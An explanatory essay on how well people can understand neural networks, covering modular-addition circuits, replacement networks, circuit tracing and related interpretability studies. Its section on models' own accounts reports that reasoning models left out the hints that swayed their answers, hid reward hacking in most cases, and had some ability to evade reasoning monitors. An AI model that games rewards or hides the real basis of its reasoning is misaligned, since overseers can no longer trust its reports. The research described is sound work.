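We can infer little about people from either possibility. An earlier version of AlphaZero may already have had a concept that no human player has. A person might also easily learn something from four examples that a network could not, particularly with a coach to answer questions.

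The grandmasters' success doesn't show that people could learn the discarded concepts. Schut and colleagues chose concepts that were likely to be teachable because they wanted to find out whether people could learn anything new from AlphaZero. They also looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, so they may have missed any that the network encodes in a more complicated way. The study is good evidence that people can learn some of the concepts they lack, but it provides almost no evidence of how many they cannot learn.

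### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts by example, without putting them into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will eventually need new words for what machines have learned. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. A new word would let people refer to a machine's concept briefly and combine it with words they already know. It would also remind them that the concept may be unfamiliar. For example, researchers named a unit in a language model the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but what it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

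Hewitt and colleagues added invented words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers trained only the numbers for the new words and left the rest of the model unchanged, so Gemma behaves exactly as before when the prompt contains none of the new words.

In two of their three experiments, they gave Gemma a new word for a human concept. One word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. In their tests, Gemma never met the length requirement with "ensure", but met it much more often with the new word. The other word meant roughly "different from your earlier answers", and they tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Ordinarily Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding a randomly chosen number was only about 20 per cent after 100 guesses, whereas random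 guessing would succeed 69 per cent of the time after ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

In the remaining experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tried to convey a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 to answers requested as the opposite. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma responded in effusive, rich language to the positive version and refused to give a recipe in response to the negative one.

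This is an ingenious way to find out what a model treats as good. But "effusive" and "not a refusal" are ordinary descriptions, so the experiment does not show that Gemma has a concept people lack, let alone one they cannot learn. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it, and suggest choosing concepts just beyond what the learner already knows.

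They also concede that any machine concept may have a natural-language description, though it may be long and cumbersome. This puts them closer to the optimists than their title suggests. They call the chess concepts alien but learnable, whereas in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense a learnable concept is not alien. They expect the gap to widen as machines overtake people, which is plausible, but a wider gap only means that people will have more to learn.

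### What a language model is ready to put into words

Language models might be easier to explain than chess programs because they learn from human writing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study published in July 2026, looked for internal states that a model is ready to express in words.

Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, at the same point in the text or later. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

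J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the vector of activations at the chosen layer, and h_final is the one at the last layer. To read a state, they multiply its activations by J and then apply the model's usual procedure for turning its last layer into scores for words. This gives a ranked list of words that the state generally makes the model more likely to use, whether or not it uses them this time.

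When the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its answer contained only the counting. In the model's internal states, the lens detected "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed these states to test what they do, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it had trouble with more complex internal reasoning.

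This finding supports the optimistic view, since some of the model's more demanding reasoning seems to depend on states that researchers can label with ordinary words. But the lens can only return words from the model's vocabulary, so it cannot identify a concept that people have no word for. It would list the nearest available words instead. In its basic form, it is also limited to words that the model stores as single units. Even a familiar label may be misleading, as with the sentiment neuron.

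Most of the model's features lie outside this verbalizable part, and the lens gives mostly uninterpretable results in roughly the first third of the layers. But features outside the verbalizable part can still represent concepts that people understand, such as parts of speech and the number of characters in a line of text. Similarly, physiologists can study how the brain keeps a person upright, even though people cannot report how their own brains do it.

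Finding words for every state would not settle whether the model uses concepts that people cannot learn, because nobody could understand a translation made of 10,000 weighted words. The model has more words in its vocabulary than its activations have dimensions, so a long enough weighted list of words may reproduce any state. The researchers therefore count a state as verbalizable only if a few words are enough.

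### What could count against either side

A single successful lesson proves that people can learn a concept. Experiments alone cannot establish that people cannot learn a concept, because students who failed might have succeeded with better examples or another year of study. Experiments therefore cannot conclusively refute the strong principle of explanatory optimism.

The weak principle is easier to test, because it is about most of a model's important behaviour. Researchers could draw a random sample of the internal features that most affect a model's outputs, without first discarding those that seem hard to teach. They could then give people examples, tools and plenty of time, and test whether those people can predict when each feature will be active on new inputs and what will happen when it is switched off.

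If people learned most of the sampled features, that would be strong evidence for the weak principle, at least for that model. If they did no better than chance on many features, the pessimist's case would be much stronger than it is today, particularly if another network could learn the same features from the same examples. The network's success would show that the examples contained enough information, so the difficulty would lie with the people or how they were taught. The more often better teaching and tools failed to help, the more reasonable it would be to believe that the concepts were alien.

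## How accurate explanations of actual models have been

Researchers have explained small networks much more accurately than large ones. The network they understand best only does addition on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, the same kind of addition makes five hours after ten o'clock three o'clock.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised these, and after about 10,000 rounds of training it began to get almost all the others right.

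Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into positions on circles. Take 100 + 50, which is 150, or 37 on a 113-hour clock:

1. Divide a circle into 113 equal steps and place each number n at step 14n, going round as often as necessary. This puts 100 at step 44 and 50 at step 22.
2. Add the two positions to get step 66.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its own position and step 66. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match and close to −1 on the opposite side of the circle. The number 37 is at step 66, so it scores 1.
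4. Do the same on four more circles, with 35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14, and add up the scores.

A single circle doesn't separate the answers well. On the first circle, 45 is at step 65 and scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct sum, 37. But on the circle that uses 35, 37 is at step 52 and 45 is at step 106, almost directly opposite. Over all five circles, 45 scores a total of about 1.4 and 37 scores 5.

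The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it adds angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 100 and 50 on the first circle, the right-hand side is −0.26 − 0.60 = −0.86, the cosine of the angle at step 66.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) raised the network's error considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. They then replaced 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the error by only 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy.

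This is strong evidence that the network uses the circles. But if replacing the network with the explanation lowers the error, the explanation has left out something the network does, even if it is only slightly harmful. The formulas also fitted the other 79 neurons less well. Nanda and colleagues described the hidden neurons' inputs and outputs, but did not explain how the neurons turned one into the other.

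Their account was still good enough to explain the network's sudden improvement on new sums, an example of grokking. The network had seemed to discover a method abruptly. By measuring how much it relied on the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that it had built the circle method gradually, between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, while its results on new sums were still poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

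### What later work corrected and completed

Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks trained on the same task take the midpoint between the two positions instead of adding the two angles. The midpoint of steps 44 and 22 lies in the direction of step 33, and doubling that gives step 66. Zhong and colleagues called this method the "pizza" and the original one the "clock". Which one a network learns can depend on the training settings, and some networks contain both.

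The pizza method is weak when two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of a circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction gives only a faint signal.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the hidden neurons do in pizza networks. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction φ, and its effect on the possible answers follows twice that angle. Adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve by dividing it into thin rectangles, with one rectangle per neuron. If there were infinitely many neurons, the total would be

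∫ max(0, cos(θ/2 + φ)) cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ), with φ running from −π to π

Here θ is the angle of the correct sum and γ is the angle of a possible answer. The result is largest when the two angles are equal, so the neurons favour the right answer.

Earlier researchers had checked this layer by running it on every input, which is no better than a table of results. Yip and colleagues put an upper limit on how far the layer departs from the formula by examining only its weights. They confirmed the account on another 150 transformers. They also found that the networks compensate for the pizza method's weakness by using a second circle with twice the frequency. Points opposite each other on the original circle coincide on the second, so their midpoint gives a strong signal there.

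McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza, which look like rival explanations, are two versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. Several whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The circles narrow down the answer in a similar but approximate way. For example, 37 and 45 are close together on the first circle but farther apart on the second.

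McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers and on clocks of many sizes. They also predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs would grow only with the logarithm of the clock's size, and their experiments confirmed this. So two researchers could disagree about whether a network uses the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm and still both be right that it narrows down the answer circle by circle.

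Multiplication on the same kind of clock seemed much harder to explain, because networks that had learned it appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to a method of analysis suited to addition. The networks use logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, or 1. When the researchers reordered the numbers by their logarithms, they found only a few frequencies. A network can look unreadable because people are describing it in the wrong terms, so we shouldn't infer too much from a failed search for an explanation.

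This work took several years and dealt with a task people already knew how to do. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis required a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for harder problems.

### Scoring an explanation by its proof

Tests such as removing a frequency show how a network behaves on average, but they reveal little about the worst that the unexplained parts could do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A better explanation should allow a proof that needs less calculation and guarantees an accuracy closer to the real one.

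Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The researchers found that each transformer gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. Given 12, 41, 40 and 7, it would give about 77 per cent of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so it outputs 41. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one case in 8,000.

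Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy without any explanation of how it works. A proof that uses an explanation can skip most of these inputs, but it has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
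| The division of the network into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the bound | 2 million | 34.9% |

Using part of the explanation makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Using more of the explanation saves much less additional work and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks were equally accurate throughout. The gap between 70.2 and 99.9 per cent reflects both what the explanation leaves unspecified and the crudeness of the proof.

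Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as a key challenge. Parts of a network may look like noise, and we may not know how the noise from different parts combines. Suppose ten components could each shift a score by one point in either direction. If their errors are independent, the total error will typically be about three points, but a proof has to allow for ten. In a large network, these allowances could grow until the proof guarantees nothing, even if the actual errors are tiny.

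This is a harsh test, because the worst combination may never occur. *Evaluating Explanations* says the test's advantage is that it can assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. The test also penalises vagueness. The statement "the network attends to large numbers" would sound right to most people, but a proof requires knowing how much more attention 41 gets than 40.

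### Models trained to be readable

Researchers can make a model easier to explain by changing how they train it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made its role easier to trace.

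One task Gao and colleagues studied was closing quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit they found, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. The circuit could still do the task after they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

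Researchers tested some circuits by fixing all of the model's other components at their average values. A circuit that passes such a test might still fail if those components were fixed at different values. The researchers also used an explanation to predict a mistake, which is a better test. One circuit estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause an error, and it did.

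On the researchers' tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But some circuits were too complicated for the researchers to explain completely, and the researchers had chosen the tasks themselves and kept them simple.

Setting more weights to zero also worsened the predictions of a model of a given size. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They also still had to discover how their model worked, unlike someone who replaces a network with a readable rule.

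A sparse model's circuit explains only that model. Gao and colleagues reported preliminary work on connecting sparse models to existing dense ones, but most researchers who study ordinary language models use a different approach.

### Replacement networks

Many hidden neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a replacement network to do part of the model's computation with units, called features, that are easier to label. Only a few features are active at any moment. One might respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to mould.

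Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the two main types. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one layer and tries to reproduce them. A transcoder takes what goes into a block of hidden neurons and tries to reproduce what comes out. In both cases, the calculation for an input h is

features = φ(Ah + b), output = C × features + d

The activation function φ sets most features to zero, and training determines A, b, C and d. For GPT-2, which has 768 activations per word or word fragment, the replacement networks have 24,576 features. Another language model usually writes the labels by summarising texts that activate each feature.

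A replacement network is a surrogate for one part of the model. Researchers fit it to the model's internal values and can compare it with the model layer by layer, which is an advantage over LIME. But it is still a different network, and the usual defence of idealised models holds only if we know when the differences matter.

### Tracing a circuit through Claude

Anthropic used replacement networks on a much larger scale in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and its companion, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers trained transcoders whose features could affect all later layers and put them in place of the model's hidden neurons. This produced a graph of how active features led to an answer.

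Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This switch to California's capital suggests that the model used the Texas features to reach its answer, and that they were not just a by-product of reading about Dallas.

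The best version of the replacement predicted the same next word as the original model only about half the time. To explain a particular answer, the researchers therefore copied the original's attention patterns and added an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the original's activations and the replacement's. With these corrections, the replacement's output on that prompt exactly matched the original's.

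That agreement is no evidence of accuracy, because the error terms guarantee it. A bank could make its 70 per cent rule match every decision by adding a note for each applicant the rule got wrong. The explanation's accuracy depends on how much of the answer comes from labelled features and how much passes through the error terms, which nobody has explained. The graph also copies the attention patterns, so it doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

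Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. That figure measures how often they found a graph useful, not how often it was accurate. They also said that even in the successful cases they had captured only a small part of the mechanism. Their examples are good evidence that some parts of a large language model can be explained accurately, but they don't show how well the method would work on randomly chosen prompts.

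### What happens when the wording changes

If a feature represents part of a sentence's meaning, we might expect it to stay active when someone replaces a word with a synonym. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five openly available language models. They used three sizes of change:

- Minor: one word becomes a synonym.
- Medium: all the meaningful words before a chosen word become synonyms.
- Major: a language model rephrases the sentence.

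Each sentence has two lists, the 20 most active features before the change and the 20 most active after it. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If 10 features are on both, for example, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

| Model | Replacement network | Minor change | Medium change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
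| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

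These overlaps are averages over the layers. An overlap of 0.79 means about 18 of the 20 features remained, and 0.13 means about five did. In GPT-2's worst layer, only about two remained after a major change.

However, Ladner and Althoff got these figures by recording the activations that the different wordings produced, drawing a box around them, and searching the box for the point where the features changed most. Suppose one wording gives two activations of 0 and 1, and another gives 1 and 0. The box also contains the point where both are 1, which neither wording produces. Their main example changes "someone" to "somebody" in a request about culturing a sample. Every feature to do with biology disappeared, but at a point that the search found in the box, and perhaps no English sentence would produce those activations.

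The overlaps therefore underestimate the overlap under ordinary paraphrases. They may still overestimate the worst-case overlap inside the box, since a better search might find a point with even less.

### Certified limits on the error

Ladner and Althoff also bounded how far a replacement network can be from the part it replaces, anywhere in the box. An attack finds an actual error, which gives a lower limit on the maximum, and a verifier proves an upper limit. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the typical maximum was between 0.055 and 0.225 for a minor change and between 0.187 and 1.935 for a major change.

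In GPT-2, the verifier showed that the layer 1 autoencoder was typically off by less than 1 on any activation. That error isn't negligible, because attacks on the input changed the model's own activations by similar amounts. Errors grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features there can still be interpreted meaningfully. The errors found by attacks grew too, so the increase was not just due to the verifier overestimating errors.

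They then retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder to keep its error small throughout the box. The certified limit fell by about 90 per cent. The average number of active features also fell, from 74 to 14, so the explanation became shorter as well as more faithful. However, the retrained autoencoder reconstructed the original sentences slightly less well. In very small boxes, retraining raised the typical certified limit from about 11 to 30, while in boxes ten times as wide, it lowered the limit from about 320 to 95.

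Retraining helped the labels much less. Only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive everywhere in the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction on 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases. A faithful explanation should change if the model processes two wordings differently.

That caveat doesn't settle how much of the change comes from the model. The prediction stayed the same on the other 79 per cent, though the steps behind it could still have changed. The two measurements also differ, because the predictions came from actual paraphrases and the overlaps from the worst point in the box. Ladner and Althoff have shown that we shouldn't assume a label found for one sentence will hold for its paraphrases, but not that the label was wrong for the original sentence.

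Their guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. Combining them into a guarantee for the whole model would require larger boxes, by about a factor of five at one layer of GPT-2. And a replacement network can be faithful overall yet have no feature for something important, such as a dangerous intention.

Ladner and Althoff also cite work that raises doubts about the features. Autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features, and automatic labels score about as well for features from a network with random weights as for features from a trained network. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of how the model works.

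### The model's own account

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is short, uses human concepts, and takes almost no extra work to obtain, so if it accurately described how the models reached their answers, there would be much less need for replacement networks.

Anthropic's circuit tracing gave an early reason to doubt models' explanations of themselves. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and adding the tens. Textbooks explain addition this way, and the model may have learned the explanation from such texts separately from learning to add.

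Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested written reasoning more systematically. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both percentages were lower on harder questions.

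In another experiment, researchers trained models in settings where incorrect answers with a certain feature earned a high reward. The models learned to exploit this on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, which suggests that the models were not omitting it just to be brief. Some of the reasoning that left it out gave elaborate arguments for the suggested answer. These explanations failed the standard of completeness because the hint had changed the outcome.

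The test measures only how often models disclose one particular influence, so a figure of 25 per cent does not mean that 75 per cent of what they write is false. Models can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) found that models have more trouble concealing their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing it out. For such tasks, the written steps are part of the computation, since the model uses them as input for what it writes next. They can still be incomplete, because each step also depends on activations that never appear in the text.

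In 2026, Anthropic's Jacobian lens found words in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states that were missing from its answer. Comparing internal states with written reasoning in the same way could reveal that a model had relied on a hint without mentioning it. The lens misses anything it has no word for, so finding nothing would not prove that the reasoning was complete.

### Is full understanding worth seeking?

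Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) observe in *Unboxing the Black Box* that most current work reverse-engineers only fragments of a network. Some of the researchers doing this work think it is a step toward full understanding, while others think explanations will not get much further.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have produced little of practical use, and that it may be impossible to compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person could grasp. They compare neural networks to the weather and the brain, which scientists often study through large-scale patterns. They recommend starting with patterns of activity that represent whole concepts and studying lower-level mechanisms only where necessary.

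The argument about compression, like the mathematical limits on explanation length, applies mainly to complete explanations of a model. The poor record of past explanations is a better reason to doubt that people can explain single mechanisms. However, explanations of modular multiplication also had a poor record until someone chose the right way to describe it.

Nanda, who explained modular addition, went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues announced that they were moving away from complete reverse-engineering. They now choose practical safety problems, measure progress on tasks that stand in for them, and try simple methods before complicated ones. For example, if a bank wants to know whether its model can infer applicants' ethnicity from their answers, a simple test of the activations may be enough,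 without a full circuit.

An advantage of this approach is that researchers can tell when they have failed. But a method can succeed at a task even if it rests on a false account of the model, and nobody could be confident that such a method would work on the next model.

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that full understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems than methods tuned to the problems of current ones. Knowing why a program fails lets a programmer fix it properly instead of trying changes until the error disappears, which may only hide the fault. He also thinks researchers can now measure the ambitious approach's progress by checking whether the circuits that perform a task are getting smaller.

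*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the pragmatic and the ambitious approach as two of six directions for the field. Barez, Wu and colleagues also warn that the gap between what models can do and people's understanding of how they do it may widen as models grow. A wider gap would make Gao's aim harder to reach, but it would also make relying on methods that work for unknown reasons more dangerous.

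Another kind of full understanding leaves out most of the detail. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say that the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can measure every weight and activation. They want a theory that predicts the broad statistics of training and performance. They point out that a map at the world's full resolution would be as large as the world and of little use.

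Such a theory could explain why networks of a certain kind tend to represent numbers as points on circles when they learn modular addition. Researchers would still have to look inside a particular network to learn that it used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Gao's proposed measure could help settle the dispute. If circuits kept shrinking while models became more capable, the pessimists' case would weaken. But a small circuit can still misdescribe the model, so it would also have to predict how the model behaves on new inputs and when someone changes the circuit's parts, as the account of nested lists did. So far, researchers have met that standard mostly on tasks simple enough for a person to do by hand.
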